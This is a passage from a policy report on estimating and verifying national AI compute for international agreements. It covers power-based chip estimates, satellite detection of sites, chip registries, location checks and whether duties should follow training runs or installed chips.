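*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied these methods to one of China's largest AI data centres. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

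They then looked for evidence that the four buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording the different colours. Three buildings seemed to be running. The fourth had received its completion filing in September but showed no sign of running, and Epoch AI expects it to start in December.

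Because some racks in running buildings are empty, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the surrounding district's reported occupancy rate, about 76%. This lowers the 286 MW to 216 MW, of which 170 MW is in the three working buildings. Epoch AI inferred the chip types from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. The resulting estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total.

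The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 1.112 million, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The central estimate for Horinger is 7% of that, and the interval spans 3% to 13%, so Horinger appears to be far smaller even at the top of the interval.

The estimate of 81,000 is less secure. If Huawei fills its racks completely, unlike the average operator in the district, the true number is about a third higher. Cottier and Bye found their result plausible because it would take only 11% of the 910Cs sold by March 2026. This is a weak check, since the chip types came from the same sales data. Huawei's documents describe its own AI servers at the campus, which is good evidence that the chips are Ascends. If they were B200s, 170 MW could run about 206,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the interval.

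Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its compute, because an Ascend 910C uses about as much power as an H100 but is only three quarters as fast. An analyst who applied Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power would overestimate Horinger's compute by a factor of 2.5.

### National electricity totals

If a site's power use can reveal its compute, the electricity used by a country's data centres might help compare its compute with that of other countries. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the standard estimates of this electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) puts the world total at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% over the same year.

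AI-focused sites used roughly a third of all data centre electricity in 2025. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030. In the slides of its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), consumption triples at AI-focused sites between 2025 and 2030 and grows by 40% at conventional sites. These growth rates fit the 2025 and 2030 totals only if AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 35% of that year's total. Their share would pass one half by 2030.

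The figures by country are older and cover data centres of every kind. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, consumption will grow between 2024 and 2030 by about 240 TWh (130%) in the United States and 175 TWh (170%) in China. This implies that in 2024 the United States used about 185 TWh (45% of the world total) and China about 103 TWh (25%).

Data centre capacity shows a similar pattern. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted over 24 GW of data centres in China, building by building, and 56 GW in the United States. It notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

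| Measure | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, all data centres (from IEA figures) | 2024 | 185 TWh | 103 TWh | 1.8 to 1 |
| Capacity, all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | About 2.3 to 1 |
| AI compute acquired (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |

If the United States and China split the cost of an inspectorate in proportion to their data centre electricity use, China would pay 36% of it, compared with 12% if they split it in proportion to their AI compute.

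Much of the difference comes from ordinary data centres, which store files, run websites and process payments. They used about two thirds of all data-centre electricity in 2025, and a country can have many of them but few AI chips. Less efficient chips add to the difference, as at Horinger.

Capacity figures show what a site could draw rather than what it uses. A 100 MW site would use 0.88 TWh a year only if it ran at full power throughout. Spencer and Singh point out that operators fill their buildings gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. Everlyn and colleagues found both high vacancy rates and a shortage of AI capacity in China, so the empty space is evidently in the wrong place for AI developers or unsuited to their servers.

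Plans are even less reliable. China has about 20 GW of projects with a completion date and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Including them would triple its apparent capacity. Spencer and Singh expect that some projects planned worldwide will never go ahead. Only about a fifth of the American projects that would generate their own power from gas had begun clearing land or building.

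On 27 November, the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more, which would replace estimates of their electricity use with figures from about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The comment period runs until late January 2027.

### Power as a check on chip counts

Power is most useful for checking chip counts at a single site that is full and has a known type of chip. SpaceX reported in its stock market filing that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had approximately 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of power. That is about 1,900 watts per chip, within 4% of Epoch AI's standard figure for server power. An image taken in September 2025, a month before the cluster came online, showed 121 cooling units, enough for about 200 MW. If SpaceX had installed twice as many chips as it reported,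 it would have needed far more power and cooling.

Even when the chips are unknown, the available power limits how much compute a site can run. With B200s, the most efficient chip in the table, 100 MW of IT power can run at most about 121,000 H100-equivalents at full speed, whatever the owner declares. Power can't be used to estimate a minimum, because the racks may be empty or full of older machines.

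Electricity use gives only a rough check on the global chip count. The 170 TWh that AI-focused sites used worldwide in 2025 equals an average draw of 19 GW, or about 15 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.3. At OpenAI's ratio, that would run 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million were in operation at the end of the year, depending on how long installation takes, but the average over the year was much lower because the stock roughly tripled. The two methods agree to within a factor of about two, so the check could reveal a very large error in the chip count but not one of 20% or 30%.

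Power is least reliable as a guide to compute when analysts compare sites or years with different chips. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Colossus 2 (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but less compute. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt among leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a three-year-old conversion factor would give less than half the true figure for a new site.

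Compute per megawatt can change much faster at a single site, and not always in the same direction. *Google Omaha*, by Epoch AI, projects that the site's IT power will rise from 237 to 395 MW by 2028 while its compute grows 4.5-fold. At Horinger, Epoch AI expects a new building with Huawei's next chips to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, which is less compute per megawatt than the site has today. Applying each site's present ratio to its future power would underestimate compute by almost two thirds at Omaha and overestimate it by nearly a fifth at Horinger.

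## What other states can check

A government that agrees to divide obligations according to compute has to check its rival's figures, while a researcher may be satisfied with an estimate based on power or customs data. The government can check some figures without the rival's consent, using satellites, other countries' trade records and its own intelligence services. To check the rest, it needs declarations, inspections or monitoring devices, all of which the rival can refuse. The table ranks six figures from easiest to hardest to check.

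| Figure | Evidence available without consent | Evidence that needs consent | How well a rival can check it without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | Satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment | Declared list of sites, visits | Well, above about 10 MW |
| Power capacity of a known site | Images of cooling units and substations | Meter readings, grid records | Fairly well, usually within a factor of 1.4 |
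| Chip imports | Trading partners' customs records, sellers' accounts | Buyers' purchase records | Fairly well for legal trade, badly for smuggling |
| Total chips | Supply estimates, intelligence | Chip registry, inspections, location checks | Roughly (7–13% of the world's stock for China) |
| Who rents the chips | Press reports, stock market filings, intelligence | Cloud companies' customer records | Badly |
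| What a training run consumed | Published model details, benchmark scores | Logs, monitoring devices, repeat runs | Very badly |

Chip imports are harder to check than large sites, but a second country usually records them too. The two countries' records can disagree, as Malaysia's and China's do. A rental contract or a training run may leave records only with the companies involved.

Intelligence services may know much more than public analysts. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that third parties find intelligence evidence hard to verify. An agency might convince its own government that China has a million more chips than it admits, but it could hardly use secret sources to make China accept a larger share of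 the duties.

### Finding undeclared sites

A state that wanted lighter duties could leave sites off its list. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, reports a test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every site above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study based on public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed if its owner concealed it, though concealment would be difficult at the upper end.

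Other states can use supply records to estimate the maximum number of AI chips that could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data covering 20.2 million chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which have been traced to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This remainder is an approximate upper bound on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

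The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence that it had violated an agreement. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is for the group's scenario Plan A, in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The group is very uncertain about the numbers, and its members had different intuitions.

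The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection, nearly as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025. That would be 1.4% or less of the world's compute only if the world had more than 100 million H100-equivalents by then, about five times the stock at the end of 2025. The same percentages of the 2025 stock would be only 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents.

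Missing a site matters less for sharing out duties than for enforcing a ban. Overlooking a Chinese site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, would have lowered the estimate of China's share by about half a percentage point. But in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the same site could complete a training run using about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's.

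### Declarations, registries and inspections

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should follow chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government systems that no state would gladly open to foreigners. New AI chips, on the other hand, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Their simplest proposal works as follows:

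1. Each country declares which data centres hold AI chips and how many chips each has.
2. A registry records the owner and location of every chip, and owners update it after a sale or move.
3. Inspectors visit the sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips.
4. If the parties fear that owners might move chips between visits, cameras and perimeter controls watch the sites continuously.

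Scher and Thiergart rated a registry as highly feasible within a year, if the political will exists. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry, and seven include on-site inspectors.

Sampling saves inspectors a great deal of work. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for n chips chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

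With 5% of the chips missing, a sample of 100 would reveal a gap with a probability of over 99%.

However, a state that wants lighter duties would leave some of its chips off the register, and checking a sample of registered chips cannot reveal those. Inspectors would therefore have to count every AI chip at the declared sites and compare the national total with the number supplied to the country. If China declared only the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it had bought legally or made by the end of 2025, the United States could dispute the figure but could not prove how many smuggled chips China had left out.

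A registry that starts at the factory would avoid this problem for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if inspectors tracked all new chips reliably, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joined the agreement. Inspectors would need access to chip plants, including those that make Huawei's chips.

Registries become more important as the monitoring threshold falls, because satellite images are less reliable for smaller sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. The satellite test suggests that images already become unreliable at sites several hundred times larger than that threshold.

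A registry with inspections could confirm hosted and owned compute. To confirm used compute, inspectors would also need the cloud companies' customer records.

### Checking where chips are

Location checks could confirm between inspections that registered chips had not moved to another country. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. A server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Because no signal travels faster than light,

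distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 km away. A quick reply to a server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip sold to a data centre in Johor was not in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply would prove little, because network congestion can also cause delay.

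*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed whether location checks could help the United States enforce its export controls. It considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and electronic methods based on satellite navigation, network connections or signal delays. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and checks based on signal delays currently meet all four requirements, as co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner.

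The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods' costs and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. The report recommends a central system of delay checks, with inspectors following up suspicious results, and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Research cited by Transformer suggests the necessary update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than a million dollars. The whole system would cost more, since it also needs servers, inspectors and a reliable record of where each chip should be.

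CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes one such gap: delay checks reveal little about chips in transit or in warehouses. They would have revealed little about the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong until someone switched the chips on.

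Another weakness is that a chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

A treaty would need stronger security than export control does. CSET studied checks meant to catch smugglers, whereas Scher and Thiergart considered a state that has physical access to its chips and might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. They judged that existing chips were probably not secure enough against such a state.

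Nvidia seems to think that tracking is technically possible. An industry association it belongs to called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on advanced chips sent abroad. Congress may include it in this year's defence bill, whose final text is due in December. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version would allow "periodic" audits instead of delay checks, without requiring the audits to be random or at short notice. The Act would help Washington locate exported chips, but it would give Beijing no information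 about chips in the United States and neither government any information about Huawei's.

### Checking what the chips did

Even a complete chip count does not show how much compute a training run used. To check this, Baker and colleagues say, inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the owner says it is and establish that nobody has done large amounts of undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

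One approach is compute accounting, in which a data centre logs everything its chips do, inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain unconfirmed for a prohibited run. Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s, which supply 36 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm 90% of those hours, 3.6 million remain. DeepSeek reported using fewer than 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3, so one month's unconfirmed hours would be enough for another model of that size. For a national total, though, an uncertainty of 10% would be a great improvement on present estimates.

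Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that inspectors could combine:

- records from security features built into the chips
- data from network taps, devices that intercept what the chips send one another
- readings from power meters and other sensors, compared with the declared work
- reports from whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think that each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence of its own. It will probably be possible to get around the methods that rely on chips, taps and sensors until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible.

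Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. The inspecting state has reason to fear that the owner has tampered with the equipment, and the owner has reason to fear that its model or data will leak. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that does not require chips trusted by both sides. Network taps capture the evidence, the owner commits to its records in advance, and computers isolated from outside networks check a random sample of those records. If 1% of the records were false and checking a false record always exposed it, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

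*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the need for monitoring grows during a pause in AI development. Compute keeps accumulating during the pause, so a state that secretly broke the agreement could catch up faster, and its rival would have less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a party gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the direction of these changes matters more than the exact number of months.

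### Unequal transparency

Estimates of American compute rest largely on what companies disclose, such as Nvidia's revenue and the capacity of OpenAI's data centres. For China, outsiders must infer much more, and Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is about four times its low estimate. The ownership data used by Koopmanschap and Barten list most of the world's chips under named companies, but give the 1.12 million attributed to China as a single total.

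Outside estimates of China's AI computing capacity also differ widely. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by the private intelligence firm Strider, puts the capacity of China's AI data centres at 750 exaFLOPS (7.5 × 10^20 operations per second), more than double the government's official target for 2025. At an H100's usual training speed, that is about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of the 1.86 million estimated from Epoch AI's figures. The estimates may differ in their dates, the sites they cover or the number format they assume. A treaty would have to specify all three before anyone could compare the totals.

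The imbalance partly reverses for training runs. DeepSeek published detailed figures for DeepSeek-V3, while OpenAI and Google have withheld the details needed to estimate the training compute of several of their largest models. But an article in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* notes that DeepSeek released no training code, so outsiders could not verify which hardware it had used.

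Beijing also has no way to audit American companies' disclosures. But it can compare them with permits, suppliers' accounts and satellite images, and American companies risk legal penalties if they mislead investors. These checks are weaker for chips that companies don't discuss, such as many of Google's TPUs, and for any compute that the US government keeps secret.

China's duties could differ substantially depending on which estimate of its compute is used. Suppose the United States and China split the cost of an inspectorate in proportion to their shares of the world's compute, and the American share is 72%. China would pay 9% of the cost if its share were 7%, and 15% if its share were 13%. Most of the estimates come from American organisations, so China would have reason to dispute the higher figure.

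Voluntary disclosure could still leave estimates biased. A government could publish records only when outsiders had overestimated its compute, which would lower its measured share even if every record was accurate. To prevent this, the parties could require full declarations before they compare estimates, or use the upper end of the range for any state that refuses inspection.

Using the upper end would reward openness, but China could object that it punishes legitimate secrecy. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a state's security. A rival with access to a detailed chip registry would know which sites to attack in a war. China would probably find the rule easier to accept if it also applied to gaps in the American data, such as undisclosed training runs and government clusters.

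The parties could also assign duties by broad bands instead of exact percentages. If every country with between 5% and 20% of the world's compute had the same duties, China would be in that band whether its share was 7% or 13%, and inspectors would not need to resolve the difference. The choice of boundaries would matter a great deal, because a boundary at 10% would put China in different bands under the two estimates.

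## Largest training runs or installed chips as the indicator

Other states can roughly estimate a country's stock of AI chips but can hardly check how much compute went into a training run, which is a practical reason to base duties on chips. Training runs might still be a better measure of risk, because a dangerous model comes from a particular run, while many chips are never used for anything dangerous.

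### The argument for runs

The case for using a state's largest training runs has three steps:

1. The gravest risks come from the most capable models.
2. Developers need the largest training runs to make the most capable models.
3. A state's largest runs therefore show how much it contributes to the gravest risks.

The first premise is plausible, but capability is only part of the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that training compute is a limited predictor of risk because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. A training run counts the same whether the developer keeps the model in a guarded data centre or publishes its weights.

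The second premise looks weaker than it did a few years ago. Grok 4 came from the largest known training run (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) but was not markedly better than smaller models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a fifth as much compute. A lead may also not last long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed-weight models had reached six to seven months earlier.

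*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers training compute a useful first filter because it correlates with capabilities and potential risks. *Beyond Training* (2026) also accepts it for selecting models for closer examination, but cites the objection that risk does not rise steadily with training compute. A filter can tolerate some errors because regulators can test the selected models and clear the harmless ones. A formula that divides duties in proportion to FLOP has no such second step. It would count a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP five times as heavily as one of 10^26, though nobody has shown that it is five times as dangerous.

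The argument also supports measuring a state's largest runs rather than the total compute of all its runs, the measure used in most published national figures. Ten runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but by the first two premises the single large run should produce the more dangerous model. However, the largest run depends even more on one company's decision than the total does.

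According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, developers can estimate training compute before they build a model. This gives training runs one clear advantage as a treaty indicator, because a state could take on duties such as safety testing before a dangerous model exists.

### The argument for chips

The case for installed chips starts from what a state could do:

1. A state that has enough chips can start a very large run quickly.
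2. The same chips support research and the mass use of finished models.
3. A state's capacity therefore shows its contribution to risk better than the runs it happens to have completed.

Recent deals support the first premise. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. xAI previously used Colossus 1, so a large cluster changed users while its chips stayed in place.

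Chips alone are not enough to make a frontier model. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented, but Epoch AI describes Meta as trying to catch up in frontier AI. The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. A state also needs skilled researchers, suitable data and a training method that works at that scale.

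The research part of the second premise is well supported. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said on a podcast that developers must test their algorithms in experiments before committing to a long and costly run. A measure of completed runs leaves out these experiments, which took most of the research compute budget at the three companies with usable figures. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related point that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more easily than any individual run.

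### How much compute frontier developers use

The main objection to counting chips is that many of them have little to do with the most capable models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It published more detailed estimates in September 2026.

The method differed by company. For OpenAI, analysts converted its disclosed power capacity. For Anthropic, they relied mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI is a rival, so its figure may be biased, but Amazon's data centres for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi point to a similar scale. For xAI, now called SpaceXAI, they added up its known sites and a small amount of rented compute.

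Google and Meta were harder to estimate because their AI labs share chips with the rest of the company. The analysts estimated how many chips each company owned, subtracted those not yet in service, and then estimated the lab's share of the remainder. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind's share could plausibly be from one third to two thirds.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
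|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total of the medians | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The last column uses the upper end of Epoch AI's range of 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. The lower end assumes a gap of six months, rather than three, between a chip's sale and its use, and dividing by it raises the share to 51%. But a longer gap would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which would bring the share back to just under half. These developers therefore probably used a minority of the world's compute.

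Epoch AI does not fully break down the remainder. Google said that in 2025 about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. Meta used roughly half of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Smaller developers, companies running models with published weights, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

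There are no similar estimates for Chinese developers, and the difference between the two countries could be large. If American companies devoted 40% of their compute to frontier models and Chinese companies 20%, an American lead of 7 to 1 in chips would be a lead of 14 to 1 in frontier compute.

The frontier share of compute is probably rising. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Dylan Patel (2026) estimates in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the two companies account for about a third of the compute coming online this year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total reach 40%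 in two and a half years and about 80% in five. If that happened, counting all chips would come much closer to counting frontier compute, at least for the United States.

### The chips behind one frontier run

A single frontier run needs a surprisingly small part of the world's chips. For a run the size of Grok 4's that lasts 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the number of H100s is

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 146,000.

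That is about 0.9% of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, or 1.2% of 12 million. The calculation uses the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips usually work twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits, so a run in an 8-bit format might need only 73,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

Even a larger run would use only a small share of the chips. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a calculation that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation in an 8-bit format would deliver 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than twice Grok 4's total, but 200,000 chips are only 1.25% of 16 million.

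A national chip count therefore gives poor warning of any particular training run. Estimates of China's stock at the end of 2025 range from 7% to 13% of the world total, a difference of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That many chips could support almost nine simultaneous runs of Grok 4's size, so China could prepare one without changing its total enough for outsiders to detect.

Developers can also enlarge their training runs without adding chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their compute to training. A 100-day run of Grok 4's size would have used about 8% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have done a run five times as large in the same time by using 42%.

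Chip counts are better at showing which states could not host such a run. If the United States had 72% of the world's compute and China 10%, all other countries together had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is enough to complete 27 runs of Grok 4's size in 100 days, so at most 27 of those countries could have hosted one in that time. The real number must be much lower, because the chips are concentrated in a few places. A country with too few chips could still train a model of that size by taking longer or renting chips abroad.

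Chip counts could also give early warning of a much larger effort, since a state could hardly gather enough chips for one without its rivals noticing. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* estimates that a US national project spending $244 billion a year for three years could support a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 240 times Grok 4's total training compute. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, that run would take about 35 million H100s, more than the world had at the end of 2025.

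### Connected and scattered chips

During training, the chips repeatedly exchange the adjustments each has calculated for the model's weights. Slow links between them make the chips spend much of their time waiting. Developers have therefore relied on ever larger single clusters, and Pilz and colleagues found that the leading ones had passed 100,000 chips by 2025. Inference needs much less coordination because a small group of chips can answer each request on its own.

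The same number of chips can provide very different training capacities, depending on whether they are connected. A site with 150,000 connected H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days. The same chips spread across 1,500 unconnected server rooms could serve millions of users or train many small models, but they could not easily complete that run together.

The size of the largest cluster in each country is useful alongside the national total. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. In theory, matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would take about 112 days at Zhangbei, 180 days at Huawei's Horinger site and 13 days at Colossus 2.

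These times assume that every site reaches 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as poorly documented, unstable and prone to bugs. If these problems reduced utilisation at Horinger to 20%, the run would take almost a year.

Developers can link sites, so inspectors could not assume that each site is a separate cluster. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that a network of American data centres could support runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030 if the connections between them had enough capacity. A treaty that counted clusters would need to define how fast a link must be for two sites to count as one cluster.

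### Three imaginary states

Three imaginary states show how much the choice of indicator matters. Suppose that they have the following AI industries:

- The renting state has no chips. Its one AI company rents 150,000 H100s abroad for 100 days and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- The advertising state has 2 million H100-equivalents, which mostly run recommender systems. Its largest cluster has 50,000. Its largest training run used 10^25 FLOP, and all its runs together used 5 × 10^25.
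- The scattered state has 300 unconnected clusters of 1,000 H100s. Each trains its own model for 100 days with 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which adds up to about 10^27.

The table shows each state's share of the three states' combined figure.

| Indicator | Renting state | Advertising state | Scattered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| All training runs added up | 32% | 3% | 65% |
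| Chips in the country | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| Largest cluster in the country | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The renting state has probably made the most dangerous model, but it would have no duties under a chip count. Assigning rented chips to the user's country would raise its share only to 6%. Its share would return to zero once the rental ended, although its company would still have the model.

Which indicator suits the advertising state depends on whether duties should follow what a state does or what it could do. Its current work contributes little to the gravest risks. It has enough chips for 13 training runs of Grok 4's size, but its largest cluster would need almost ten months to complete one. If it could link its sites and hire experienced researchers, the size of its largest run would greatly underestimate how much it could contribute to those risks.

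If a treaty added up all training compute, the scattered state would have the largest share, even though each of its models used less than 1% as much compute as the renting state's. This is a good reason to compare states by their largest run instead of their total. The scattered state's share would then be low, but it could still pose a risk, because even a small run can produce a dangerous specialised model.

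### Using both indicators

A treaty could use training runs to measure what a country is doing now and installed chips to measure what it could do. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a domestic version, in which companies would notify their government before a frontier run and report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster as examples of thresholds in regulatory proposals.

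An agreement between states could use each indicator for the duties it fits best. The size of a state's largest training runs could determine how much safety testing it must require and how well its developers must protect their models, while the number of chips it has could determine how many inspections it accepts. A state that trained a large model on rented chips would then have to test the model, and a state that used its chips for advertising would have to let inspectors confirm that they were still used for that. The parties would not need to combine runs and chips into one number.

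Splitting a cost between countries requires a single number, and how to weight training runs against chips would be contentious. If the United States and China split a bill in proportion to the training compute of their known large models in mid-2025, China would pay about 7%. If they split it by chip compute acquired since 2022, China would pay 12%. Weighting the two measures equally would make its share about 10%. China would therefore have reason to favour training runs and the United States to favour chips, and no evidence about risk shows which weights are right.

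Combining the two indicators would not make a state's declared training runs much easier to check. Inspectors could in principle compare the declared runs with the most the state's chips could have completed. But at 40% utilisation, China's chip stock at the end of 2025 could have completed about 46 runs of Grok 4's size in a year, so a declaration that left out several runs of that size would still be consistent with the chip count.

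## Counting only frontier-scale compute or all compute

A treaty that bases duties on training runs has to specify which runs count. It could count only the largest, on the theory that small models pose little danger, or count all of them. Governments that regulate AI companies have mostly set a frontier threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra duties. Thresholds suit a regulator who wants a short list of models to examine, but they can produce very uneven results when used to compare countries.

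### Three formulas

Let C be the compute of a training run and T the frontier threshold. A country's figure could be any of the following:

1. number of runs = how many of its runs have C > T
2. frontier compute = the sum of C over its runs with C > T
3. total compute = the sum of C over all its runs

Dividing a country's figure by the world's gives its share. Under the third formula this is its total share.

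Suppose Country A has completed one run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP and five of 2 × 10^25. Country B has completed three runs of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and thirty of 2 × 10^25. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, each country's share of the combined total is as follows.

| Formula | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
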